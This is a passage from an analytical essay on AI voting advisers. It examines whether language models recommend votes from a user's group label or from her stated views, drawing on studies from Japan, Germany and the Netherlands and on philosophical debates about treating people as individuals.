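The researchers also replaced the speeches with invented ones that argued the opposite side. Predictions changed little for members of centrist groups, but they changed much more often for members on the far left and the right. Without a profile, the models' votes tended to match those of the centre-left and liberal groups, so the predictions that changed most easily were for members whose votes differed most from that default. The invented speeches may also have differed from the real ones in length or style, which could explain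 part of the effect. If the pattern holds for voters, an AI delegate could drop a user's view because the model leans the other way, even when that view is typical of the user's group.

Leah von der Heyde, Anna-Carolina Haensch and Alexander Wenz had earlier found a similar weakness with German voters. They gave GPT-3.5 profiles of survey respondents that included party attachment and views on immigration and inequality, and asked how each person had voted in the 2017 federal election. Even with these views in the profiles, the model predicted the votes of a party's typical supporters better than those of other voters. It also predicted too many votes for the Greens and the Left.

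### Models that followed a stated view

The strongest evidence that models follow stated views comes from Japan's general election of February 2026. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI a total of 36,300 requests for voting advice, using 1,100 invented voter profiles that they submitted repeatedly over the last week of the campaign.

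Each profile included the voter's gender and region, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Most also included the voter's position on one of 12 issues, such as nuclear power or amending the constitution. The models then chose one of 11 parties for the voter.

Adding a position on one issue changed a model's probability of recommending a particular party by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party to women 0.5 to 7 points less often than to men, and region mostly made no significant difference. In a post on Free Systems, Hall concludes that the models behave more like "policy-sorting engines" than like tools for demographic targeting.

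The paper compares voters who gave a position with voters who gave none, although Hall's post describes the 50 to 98 points as the effect of changing a position. That range is also for the issues with the largest effects. Support for amending the constitution raised recommendations for the Liberal Democrats by 50 to 68 points, depending on the model, while opposition raised recommendations for the Communist Party by 37 to 98. Positions on economic issues such as the consumption tax had smaller effects and spread the recommendations across more parties.

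Stating a position also made some models more willing to choose a party for the voter. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to choose in 66% of requests that gave only demographic facts, but almost never declined when the voter gave a position. GPT-5 Mini declined in 55% of requests without a position and less often in those with one.

Newer models may well follow instructions better, which could partly explain why these results seem to reverse what Liu and colleagues found. But the Japanese test also favoured the stated view in two ways. Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall introduced each position as the most important policy for the voter, which told the model how much weight to give it. Their profiles also contained no party or ideology, so the model never had to weigh the position against a political label.

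Gender can be a strong cue when a model has no other information about a person. In the American test by Qi and colleagues, Claude assigned all women to one candidate and all men to the other based on gender alone. But gender is a weak guide to a person's view of the Japanese constitution, so the models in Japan could follow the stated position without going against a strong cue. A closer test of Marta's problem would describe a voter as a conservative who opposes amending the constitution, and check whether the advice follows the label or the stated view.

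### When one opinion becomes a new label

The Japanese results also show that a model can follow a person's stated views and still give doubtful advice. All five models mainly recommended the Communist Party, which holds about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house, to voters with left-leaning positions. Two smaller parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, took equally left-wing positions on issues such as nuclear power and the constitution, and there was also a larger centre-left party. In a follow-up in March 2026, the strongest models then available from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic did the same.

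Each voter had given a view on only one issue, but the party she was sent to has views on all twelve. A pacifist who opposes amending the constitution might also want lower immigration and a smaller state, but the models could not know that. They treated her single opinion as a new label and assumed she was a typical person of the left. If Marta told her delegate only that she wants higher taxes on the rich, it might similarly switch from treating her as a typical conservative to treating her as a typical progressive, and it would then get her view on abortion wrong.

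Miyazaki and Hall trace the convergence to the information the models could reach. The Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper on a free website, while major Japanese newspapers try to block AI systems from reading their sites. The models often classified the party's site as news media, and it was among the most cited sources for most of them.

This explanation doesn't fit all their results equally well. The two versions of Grok leaned most strongly towards the Communists when a voter opposed amending the constitution, but they cited national newspapers more than any other type of source. The researchers also compared models with and without web search, and Grok with and without posts from the social network X, but they left separating the effects of searching and training to future work.

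A German test suggests that the distortion does not always favour the left. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model received voters' positions and priorities on the issues. For just under 70% of voters, it chose the same party as a calculation based on experts' ratings of the parties. But it recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, while the calculation did so for 20%, and it rarely recommended the left-wing Die Linke. A model can still match voters to the wrong party when it has their priorities and several of their positions, which are much better information than one opinion.

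### What a person's own statements add

A delegate that follows Marta's stated views still has to predict the views she leaves out. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) measured how much a person's own statements help with such predictions. They turned World Values Survey answers into short statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model then read some of a person's statements and predicted that person's answers to other questions.

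GPT-4o predicted 54.8% of a person's answers correctly when it had no information about her. Demographic facts raised this to 60.3%, 50 of her own statements raised it to 60.6%, and 200 statements raised it to only 63.5%. On these figures alone, a person's views seem hardly more useful than her demographic labels.

But other methods predicted answers much more accurately from the same statements, as the next table shows. In the column for broad answers, a prediction counts as right if it falls on the correct side, such as feeling secure or insecure. In the column for detailed answers, it must match the exact degree, such as very secure or quite secure.

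| Method | Broad answers right | Detailed answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among people with similar statements | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on survey answers, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

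Predicting the most common answer worldwide for everyone was more accurate than using GPT-4o with 200 of a person's own statements. That rule uses nothing about the individual, so GPT-4o must have lacked accurate information about how people usually answer, or failed to use it. On detailed answers, GPT-4o did worse with the 200 statements than with demographic facts.

Llama 3.1 8B initially predicted 54.3% of the broad answers correctly from 200 statements. After Liwei Jiang and her co-authors trained it on other people's survey answers, it predicted 74.7% correctly from the same kind of information. The statements were already informative, but the model first had to learn which opinions tend to go together among real people.

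The researchers also trained one version of the model on demographic facts and another on people's own statements. When given the kind of information it was trained on, the demographic version predicted 67.4% of broad answers and the statement version predicted 73.5%. Compared with predicting the most common answer worldwide, demographic facts added about 2.5 points and a person's own statements added about 8.5.

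The respondents came from more than 70 countries, however, and people in different countries disagree about many things, so the gain might be larger or smaller among people who share a country and a label, such as American conservatives. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might use 200 statements better without extra training. That needs testing, because Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models given only demographic facts did no better than a lookup table.

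The method based on similar people still infers Marta's views from a group. It finds the people in the survey who gave the most answers in common with her, then predicts that she holds their majority view. Because these people are chosen for their shared opinions rather than a shared label, they are a much better reference class for her, but the method got about one broad answer in four wrong.

### Whether the label still helps

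Once a delegate knows many of Marta's opinions, "conservative" may have nothing left to add. In symbols, if *v* is her view on a new question, *S* is what she has said and *g* is her label, the label is redundant when

Pr(*v* | *S*, *g*) = Pr(*v* | *S*)

Jiang and colleagues found that adding demographic facts to a person's own statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant. The gain was significant for the smaller GPT-4o mini, probably because it made less use of the statements.

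In another test, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*) used ratings from 5,002 Americans who had each marked about 22 online comments as toxic or not toxic. Their basic model had a separate component for each person, trained on that person's earlier ratings. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation.

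The shared components did not significantly improve the predictions. Predictions for women scored 62.2 out of 100 without the components and 62.3 with them. When the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the score was 62.4. The model apparently learned enough from a person's own ratings that using her real group helped no more than using a random one.

Matthias Orlikowski and his co-authors accept that a group can provide a base rate, especially when nothing is known about the individual. They tested only one attribute at a time, with a small language model, and combinations might have helped more. Political views may depend more on ideology than judgments of toxicity depend on demographic groups, so a label like "conservative" could stay useful for longer as more is learned about a person.

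These results support a delegate that starts with the label and relies on it less as the person states more opinions. Nobody has yet shown how many opinions the delegate would need before it could ignore the label. Fifty statements were enough for GPT-4o to be as accurate as it was with demographic facts, but few voters would write down fifty opinions, and a better model might need far fewer.

### Interviews and the views they record

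An interview can collect many opinions without asking a person to write them down. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of long interviews with about 1,000 people and had it answer survey questions as each of them. Kreutner and colleagues cite the main result: on the General Social Survey, the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

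That figure is easy to misread, because it is a ratio:

accuracy score = share of answers the model predicts correctly / share of answers the person repeats

If people repeat 80% of their answers after two weeks, a score of 85% means that the model predicts 68% of their answers correctly, because the score is the model's accuracy divided by people's own consistency. This adjustment is fair for comparing the model with the best result anyone could expect. But a person who follows the model's advice on a ballot is affected by all its errors, including those caused by her own unstable answers.

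More text about a person does not always improve predictions. Kreutner and colleagues tried a similar approach with politicians, using summaries of their Wikipedia articles instead of interviews. Their best model scored 0.779 with the summaries, slightly below the 0.793 it scored with a short list of facts that included party and European group. The smallest Qwen model improved with the summaries, from 0.670 to 0.697. This is only weak evidence against interviews, because a biography mostly describes a politician's career, whereas an interview records what a person thinks in her own words.

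A more basic objection is that an interview can shape the views it records. In a 1948 American experiment, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked people whether the United States should admit Communist reporters from abroad. When this question came first, 36% said yes. When people were first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, 73% said yes, presumably because they wanted to be consistent.

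An AI delegate that interviewed Marta would face the same problem on a larger scale. She might support abolishing the death penalty more firmly if it first asked her about wrongful convictions than if it first asked about murder victims. It would also choose each new question based on the previous answer, so two people who started with the same views could be asked different questions and end up with different recorded values. The delegate could then base its advice on Marta's stored answers for years.

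Repeating the survey two weeks later does not answer this objection. If the interview gave someone a lasting new opinion, her later answers would match the model's predictions as well as if she had held it all along. To measure the interview's effect, researchers would have to interview a random half of a sample, give everyone the same survey, and compare the two halves. An average difference would show that the interview had changed some people's opinions, but it would not identify those people.

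A person who has never thought about bail reform may welcome a conversation that helps her form an opinion, and that opinion may be better considered than her first reaction. She also needs to know whether she would still hold it if the questions had come in another order or from a less sympathetic interviewer. A delegate could test this on the issues that matter most by asking her again later in different words.

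The objection is a reason to be cautious about treating interview answers as fixed facts, but it does not favour going back to the label. "Conservative" is also an answer to a question, and a person might choose another word if offered more options. Her answers about particular issues can be unstable too, but they at least concern the decisions the delegate has to make.

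## What is wrong with judging a person by the group

Marta's delegate read two words about her and gave her ten recommendations, three of which did not fit her views. Suppose another voter, Clara, typed the same two words and got the same list. Clara holds the usual conservative view on every measure, so all ten recommendations fit her views.

Only Marta can complain that she got bad advice. But the delegate had no more information about Clara than about Marta, and it would have given Clara the same list if she had believed the opposite on all ten measures. If Clara can fairly complain about that, judging people by their group can wrong them even when the judgement is correct, and more accurate base rates would not fix the problem.

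### Bad advice as a loss

The size of Marta's loss depends on what we compare the advice with. The delegate was wrong on three of the four measures she cares about, whereas flipping a coin would have given two wrong answers on average. A delegate that asked her about those measures could have got all four right.

If she follows the advice, she votes to keep a death penalty that she wants to abolish. Her vote will almost never decide the ballot measure, but she still loses her own say in it.

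A delegate that gives someone bad advice has not always treated them badly. If it had no way to learn more about them, it was only unlucky. Marta has a stronger complaint because her delegate could have asked about her values, although it could have asked Clara just as easily.

### The claim to be treated as an individual

The argument that the delegate wrongs both women has four premises:

1. People form their own political views, and two people with the same label can form different ones.
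2. Anyone who advises a person, or acts for her, on a matter that depends on her views owes it to her to take account of them, if evidence of them is available at a reasonable cost.
3. The delegate could have got that evidence by asking a few questions, and it did not ask.
4. Failing to give people what one owes them wrongs them, even if it does them no harm.

A language model may not be able to owe anyone a duty. If it can't, the duty falls on the company that let it answer without asking.

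Surveys support the first premise, and the third describes what happened. Philosophers disagree about the other two, which concern what taking account of a person requires and whether failing to do it is wrong when nobody is worse off.

### Using the available information

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment reflects all the relevant information, "statistical or non-statistical", that is reasonably available. This definition permits the use of a group base rate. The delegate's mistake with both women was to rely on the base rate alone when it could have asked.

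In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) examines this definition through a dispute at Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter. In 1965 its managers told employees not to serve young troublemakers, and the employees refused anyone who looked gay or transgender. The Janus Society, a gay rights group, handed out leaflets asking Dewey's to judge customers by how they behaved. An employee could have talked to a teenager before refusing him, but he might have lost his job for breaking the policy. What information counts as reasonably available therefore depends on how difficult or risky it is to get. Marta's delegate could get it by taking a few seconds of her time.

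Beeghly has two objections to the definition. First, she imagines a man raised in a closed sect who rides a bus past the protest and thinks the protesters are degenerates. He has no better information and can't get any, so by the definition he treats them as individuals, but he plainly wrongs them. Second, she points out that someone can misjudge a cup by ignoring available information, and nobody thinks this wrongs the cup, so the definition does not explain why people have a claim to be treated as individuals when cups do not.

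The cup example is a problem for Clara's complaint. Not asking her was careless, and carelessness matters when it leads to bad advice, but the advice she got was good. Lippert-Rasmussen would probably agree that she has no complaint. According to Beeghly, he explains wrongful discrimination by the harm it does and doesn't think that failing to treat people as individuals is wrong in itself.

### Respect for a person's own choices

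A rival account starts from autonomy, a person's capacity to shape her own life. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) argues that people's individuality calls for respect, but that respecting it does not require us to stop generalising from groups. His definition, which Beeghly quotes in a later version, has two conditions. First, anyone who judges a person must give reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life. Second, a judgement about her choices must not disparage her capacity to make them.

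Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, adds that respect can require us to consider certain facts about a person but never requires us to ignore relevant ones. On this view, we can respect her and still make predictions about her, if those predictions are well informed and "suitably humble".

Beeghly illustrates the condition about disparagement with two people who predict that a woman will pick up a baby at a party. One might expect it because women usually do, and the other because he thinks biology forces women to love babies. Only the second treats her as having no choice.

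A delegate could make the same mistake by telling Clara, "As a conservative, you will want to keep the death penalty." The prediction is correct, but it treats her view as something her group has settled. Asking "Most conservatives oppose repeal. Do you?" uses the same base rate but leaves the decision to her. Eidelson's account can therefore explain how a correct prediction might wrong Clara, while an objection to bad advice cannot.

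Beeghly objects that the man on the bus meets these conditions too. He can't learn about the protesters' lives from his seat, and he condemns conduct that he thinks they chose freely. She concludes that failing to treat people as individuals explains only some wrongful stereotyping, and that this complaint always depends on a deeper value.

That conclusion is compatible with Clara's complaint. The case of the man on the bus shows that someone can treat people as individuals and still wrong them, but Clara's complaint is that the delegate did not treat her as an individual at all. Voting also involves a deeper value, because a vote is supposed to record the voter's own judgement. Suppose a waiter brings a customer the fish because most people order it. Even if she wanted the fish and so lost nothing, she didn't choose her meal.

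The complaint is mild if Clara reads the list and decides whether to follow it. It is more serious if an AI delegate votes her shares without showing her the decisions, because she then never uses her own judgement.

Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, doubt that autonomy is the right starting point. They argue that wrongly locking someone up violates her autonomy but need not ignore her individuality. They think we should recognise people as agents in the right capacity, which is sometimes as members of a group. They imagine two students who apply together to a college that teaches through collaboration. The admissions officer reads their CVs separately and ignores their joint letter, so he treats them only as individuals when they are also acting together.

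An AI delegate could make that mistake with a trade unionist. If she asks how to vote as her branch's representative at a union conference, she may want the branch's position even where she disagrees with it. In a general election, she presumably wants advice based on her own views. The label is the same in both cases, so the delegate also has to know whether she is voting for her branch or for herself.

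### Whether a correct belief can wrong someone

Some philosophers think that a belief about a person can wrong her, regardless of how anyone acts on it. Basu, in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, argues that this can happen even when the belief is true and she never learns of it. Her example closest to Clara's case is Sherlock Holmes, who works out people's habits from stains and calluses. His conclusions are usually correct and often trivial, but people resent them. Basu thinks this is because he treats people as objects to be "studied, predicted, and managed".

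In another example, a waiter named Spencer expects a Black diner to tip less than white diners. He cites studies that report such a difference on average and says he feels no hostility. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu accepts both points but argues that he still wrongs the diner, because an unjust society can produce evidence that supports racist beliefs. She defends only the possibility that some beliefs wrong people and does not try to say which ones do.

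These examples don't easily apply to Clara. Spencer's belief matters partly because of the long history of racism behind it, and Clara's label has no comparable history. Holmes is a better match, but in the scene Basu quotes, he also tells Watson that his shape shows he eats a lot of custard tarts, so Watson may just be annoyed by the rudeness.

Philosophers call this supposed wrong "doxastic", meaning that it concerns belief. *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* defends the idea and argues that a belief can wrong someone even if it is true and flattering. *There is no such thing as doxastic wrongdoing* rejects the idea and separates the belief itself from other things that may be wrong in the same examples.

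Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, describe a puzzle about how a belief can wrong someone. Moral considerations have no bearing on whether a belief is true, so they seem to be the wrong kind of reason to give it up. If the evidence for the belief is weak, that is already a reason to give it up, and morality seems to add nothing. They respond that beliefs are part of how we relate to people, which includes taking account of what they tell us.

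The dispute matters less for AI delegates than for Holmes. It is unclear whether language models have beliefs, but a delegate can act objectionably without them. For example, it may recommend votes without asking the user, tell her what she thinks, or store its guess as her opinion.

### All evidence about people is statistical

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has questioned whether it is wrong to rely on a sound generalisation that has exceptions. In a passage that Beeghly quotes, he writes that the idea that it is wrong "may not even be plausible". Everyone relies on such generalisations. In one of Beeghly's examples, a lost child in a shop looks for someone in a uniform, expecting help, and does nothing wrong. *Differences that make a difference* similarly describes profiling as a universal feature of human thought, but it acknowledges the complaint of an ambitious young woman whose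 employer expects her to leave and raise children.

Even Marta's own words are statistical evidence of how she will vote. If she says she supports repealing the death penalty, the delegate can predict her vote only because people who say this usually vote for repeal, though some misread the question or change their minds.

Schauer is right about this, and neither Lippert-Rasmussen nor Eidelson denies it. But some statistical evidence still depends on what a particular person thinks. Marta's answer would probably have been different if she had opposed repeal, while the base rate for conservatives would have stayed the same, so the base rate cannot distinguish her from Clara.

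Suppose that 75% of conservatives oppose repeal and that 5% of people on each side give the wrong answer when asked. If Marta says that she supports repeal, the odds that she really opposes it fall from 3 to 1 to

3 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.16

This is a probability of about 14%. One imperfect answer changed the best recommendation, and the delegate still used the base rate to interpret that answer.

### She chose the label herself

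Marta could have typed something other than "conservative Catholic". It may seem unfair to give a system a description and then object when the system uses it.

Beeghly uses the example of a 1966 photograph in which the activist Barbara Gittings pickets for gay rights. An onlooker who guessed that she was a lesbian would have been right, and Gittings wanted people to see her that way. Beeghly finds nothing wrong with the guess if the onlooker is ready to revise it.

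But people who give a label don't accept everything others associate with it. Marta told the delegate that she was conservative, and it concluded that she opposed repeal. How far she accepted that inference depends on what she knew. If the delegate offered to ask her about each measure and warned that it would otherwise follow the majority of conservatives, and she declined the offer, she has little to complain about. If it gave her only one small box headed "Describe your politics", the designer was partly responsible for her short answer.

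A stronger objection is that a political label expresses a commitment. People don't choose their age, but Marta chose to call herself a conservative, and that choice is evidence of what she values. On Eidelson's account, a delegate would fail to respect her if it ignored that choice. Munch and Knudsen's account supports using the label for a similar reason. They defend a father in an emergency room who assumes that a person in a white coat is a doctor, because being a doctor explains both the coat and the ability to help. Likewise, a person's convictions may explain both her label and her votes.

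This is a good reason to treat "conservative" differently from "woman", which says much less about a person's political choices.

However, the label does not show which commitments led her to choose it. Marta might call herself a conservative only because of her views on abortion. She also called herself a Catholic, and that commitment weighs against the death penalty. A delegate that respects her choices would give weight to both labels, but more to what she says about the measure itself.

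### Predicting what a patient would want

Medical ethicists have argued about a similar problem for years. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, her doctors and relatives often try to choose the treatment she would have chosen, which ethicists call substituted judgement. In a 2006 review of earlier studies, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that the people who decide for patients, usually relatives, predicted the patients' preferences correctly only 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when they had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

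In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to help relatives make treatment decisions for a patient. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various conditions, then use a statistical model to relate the answers to characteristics such as age and sex. Relatives could then see what people like the patient tend to want. In 2000, William Smucker and colleagues had already found that the most common preference predicted elderly patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as the patients' chosen representatives did.

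Another argument for the predictor is based on autonomy. If patients should get the treatment they would have chosen, a more accurate method means that their wishes are followed more often. A method that is 75% accurate instead of 68%, for instance, would make seven more correct predictions in every hundred.

Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 that the predictor relies on bare statistics, which many people reject in court. In a well-known example by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 have paid. The probability that any one spectator got in without paying is 50.1%. Civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not, yet it seems wrong to rule against a spectator on that figure alone. Sharadin concludes that if bare statistics are a serious problem in court, they should worry us in hospitals too.

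In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered one explanation of the rodeo example. They argued that such statistical evidence is not sensitive to the truth, because the figure would be the same even if this spectator had paid. A predictor that uses only age and sex has the same weakness, and so does a delegate that uses only Marta's label.

But a court that lacks proof can dismiss the claim, whereas a hospital must either treat the patient or withhold treatment, and either could be against her wishes. If the hospital refuses to use statistics, it still has to rely on someone's guess, which may be less accurate. The objection to relying on bare statistics therefore seems weaker in a hospital than in court.

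Other critics focus on the kind of information a predictor uses. Stephen John argued in 2014 that some ways of categorising patients could be incompatible with respecting their autonomy. For example, a woman might refuse a ventilator because of her faith, while the model predicts her refusal from her age, which played no part in her reasons. E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and Wendler replied in 2022 that objections based on autonomy do not justify rejecting the predictor. Jakob Mainz then suggested that a patient might not want an algorithm to predict her preferences at all. Doctors could often find that out by asking her while she is well.

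In 2024, Brian Earp and co-authors including Rid and Wendler proposed a personalised version, a language model tuned on a patient's own material, such as emails, social media posts and earlier treatment decisions. Its predictions would depend on things she had written and chosen, which partly answers the complaint about bare statistics. They presented it as an untested proposal, and Sharadin replied the same year that such predictors were neither technically feasible nor ethically desirable.

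Few people discuss ventilators in their emails, so the model would have to infer a patient's wishes from remarks on other subjects. It would probably need data from other people to do that well, like the small model that Jiang and colleagues trained on survey answers. But it could still make different predictions for two people of the same age and sex.

### Marta can be asked

The patient preference predictor seems a weak precedent for AI delegates that rely on labels, because the strongest argument for it is that the patient can no longer say what she wants. Marta can, so using the same base rate may be a poor substitute for asking her on her phone, even though it may be the best information available in a hospital. If she has no opinion or no time to answer, she can leave a measure blank.

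Questions do have a cost, since she asked for help partly to save time. Let *p* be the probability that she holds the group's usual view, *w* the value to her of a recommendation that fits, and *c* the cost of answering a question. If her answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *w* > *c*

If a fitting recommendation is worth ten minutes of her time and a question takes her half a minute, the delegate should ask whenever the chance of a misfit is above 5%. It should clearly ask about the death penalty, since a quarter of conservatives in the example disagree with the majority.

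The formula counts only the loss from bad advice. By that measure, the half minute Clara spends answering is wasted, because her recommendation stays the same. But if she has a claim to be treated as an individual, she gains something by answering, because the recommendation now depends on what she thinks.

Marta may have no view on a water bond, and in that respect she is closer to the unconscious patient. Unlike the patient, though, she can form a view once the delegate explains what the bond would pay for and what it would cost her.

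## Who bears the errors

In the earlier example of ten issues, a delegate that always recommended the usual view made 2.5 errors per member on average. That average does not show which members got the wrong recommendations.

### Spread and concentrated errors

Who gets them depends on whether people who reject one usual view tend to reject the others too. The correlation *ρ* between departures is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the same people always depart. For *n* issues and a share *p* who hold each usual view, the variance of a member's number of wrong recommendations *X* is

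Var(*X*) = *n* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With ten issues and *p* at 75%, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 when *ρ* is 0 to 4.3 when *ρ* is 1, while the average stays the same. The table shows how the errors are distributed in three invented groups.

| Wrong recommendations out of ten | Unrelated departures (*ρ* = 0) | Loosely related (*ρ* = 0.2) | Same quarter always departs (*ρ* = 1) |
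|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 23.1% | 75% |
| One to four | 86.6% | 57.3% | 0% |
| Five to nine | 7.8% | 19.2% | 0% |
| All ten | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 25% |

The middle column shows the result if the tendency to depart varies smoothly between members (a beta distribution). Even with this loose relation, about a fifth of the members get half of all the wrong recommendations.

There is only indirect evidence on whether the same people in a group tend to depart from its usual views on many questions. Broockman and Lauderdale cited a finding that one left-right dimension explains about 30% of the variation in the public's answers. For ten questions, that implies an average correlation between answers of roughly 0.2. The correlation is probably lower among people who all call themselves conservative, since the label already accounts for some of it. Real opinion therefore seems much closer to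 the pattern in which dissent is spread across the group than to the one in which a fixed quarter dissents on everything. Errors may still be concentrated on some people. For example, someone who calls herself conservative only because of her faith might reject the usual conservative view on every economic question.

Clustering matters more when the delegate chooses a candidate. Suppose one candidate takes the usual conservative side on all ten issues, the opponent takes the other side, and the issues matter equally. The opponent is the better choice only for members who depart from the conservative side on six or more issues. These members make up 2% of the group if departures are unrelated, 12% if *ρ* is 0.2, and 25% if the same quarter of members departs on every issue. The delegate's accuracy on the issues is 75% in all three cases.

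Concentrated errors are at least easy to notice. A user who disagreed with all ten recommendations would probably stop using the delegate, but a user with two recommendations that don't match their values might never notice them.

### Advice to German voters

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (November 2026), William John Atkinson and Paul Saproza tested advice that used no group label. For each of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election, they gave Gemini 3 Flash the voter's positions on three issues: taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy versus economic growth. They also included how important each issue was to the voter, but no information about the voter's age, class or party.

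To judge the advice, Atkinson and Saproza scored how well each of seven parties matched a voter:

match = −Σ *w*ᵢ × |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ|

Here *x*ᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i* and *z*ᵢ is the party's, both on a scale from 1 to 11, and *w*ᵢ is the importance she gives the issue, from 1 to 5. The party positions come from a survey of experts. A perfect match scores zero, and disagreement lowers the score.

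Just over 50% of the voters would have matched better with the party Gemini chose than with the party they had voted for, and just over 12% would have matched worse. Just over a third had already voted for the party Gemini chose. For 32%, another party would have been a better match than Gemini's choice. The average gain over the actual vote was 7.84 points, which is like moving about 1.5 steps closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance.

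Voters with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most, and voters with the least formal education gained 32% more than those with the most. Less interested and less educated voters had more to gain because they are less likely to know where the parties stand. A model that works from stated positions can narrow a gap between voters as well as create one.

Gemini's mistakes favoured some parties, though. Most of the extra voters to whom it recommended the far-right AfD were people whom the formula matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP. It recommended the Social Democrats to most of those whom the formula matched with the left-wing Die Linke, which got under 2% of Gemini's recommendations instead of about 5%. When Gemini chose the wrong party, it usually chose one on the correct side of politics. When the researchers ran the test again, 15% of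 voters got a different party but the totals hardly changed, so chance doesn't explain why Gemini favoured some parties.

Gemini also rarely recommended BSW, the party that Sahra Wagenknecht founded in 2024 after leaving Die Linke. Yet people who had voted for BSW or Die Linke appeared to benefit most. With other characteristics held constant, their match improved by about 10.1 and 9.5 points more, respectively, than that of Christian Democratic voters. Atkinson and Saproza write that these two groups also fell furthest short of their best available match. Their regression gives this claim little support, because neither group's shortfall differs significantly from that of Christian Democratic voters. Supporters of the AfD and the Greens had smaller shortfalls than Christian Democratic voters.

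It is doubtful that BSW and Die Linke voters would really have gained, because the score covers only three issues. Someone who voted for BSW because it campaigned against sending weapons to Ukraine could lose by following Gemini, even though her score improved.

### The voters who match BSW

Commentators often describe BSW as left-wing on economics and conservative on culture, which would make its natural voters cross-pressured. An invented voter of this kind wants generous social services and tight limits on immigration, and gives both issues the highest importance. On scales where 11 means the most services and the tightest limits, she is at 10 on both. A party with a similar mix, at 9 on both, scores −10. A right-wing party at 3 on services and 11 on immigration scores −40, and a left-wing party at 11 and 2 scores −45. If an adviser overlooks the mixed party, the formula ranks the right-wing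 party first, although it opposes her on social services, one of the two issues she cares about most.

Something similar may have happened in Germany, where the formula matched some voters with BSW but Gemini matched a sizeable share of them with the AfD. The voters whom the formula matched with BSW were a small part of the sample, and the study does not measure how much they lost.

The cross-pressured voters in this study are those whose own answers match BSW's positions, whichever party they chose. BSW's voters are a different group. On average they would have gained a lot from choosing another party, so many of them cannot have been close to BSW on these issues. Assuming that they share its mixture of views would be the fallacy of division.

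### The Dutch test

The Dutch data protection authority found a stronger distortion before the general election of October 2025. It used statements from two established online voting guides, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to build profiles that each fitted one party, then asked four chatbots for the three best parties for each profile (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat with 200 profiles per party (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025).

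The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). The PVV received about 30% of first places and GroenLinks-PvdA about 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Published accounts of the test name eleven parties. With equal numbers of profiles for each party, an accurate adviser would have put one of these two first in fewer than one case in five.

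The chatbots almost never ranked four parties first, even for profiles that matched those parties exactly: the farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democratic CDA, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK, which campaigns for ethnic minorities. The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect, because one party on each side draws in the voters around it. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that models may pick the biggest party on a user's side as a safe choice, and that they can fail to distinguish parties with similar views. Size and fame can't fully explain the pattern, because the chatbots recommended JA21, a young party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

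The profiles were artificial and each fitted a party, so the test did not directly measure how heterodox or cross-pressured voters fare. A perfectly orthodox CDA supporter could get bad advice even when it was based on all her stated views, while a typical PVV supporter was much less likely to. The errors were therefore concentrated, but among supporters of particular parties rather than people with unusual opinions.

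The German results were milder, and Gemini's totals for the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens were close to the formula's. That test used a newer model and included the issues that mattered most to each voter in the model's input. Either change could explain the difference.

### A second opinion that repeats the first

A voter who doubts one chatbot can ask another, but this helps only if the second makes different mistakes. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision by one employer's software is usually not a serious wrong in itself, because the applicant can try elsewhere. The wrong becomes serious, they argued, when many employers use the same software and it shuts the same people out everywhere for no good reason. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the same danger for loan applicants.

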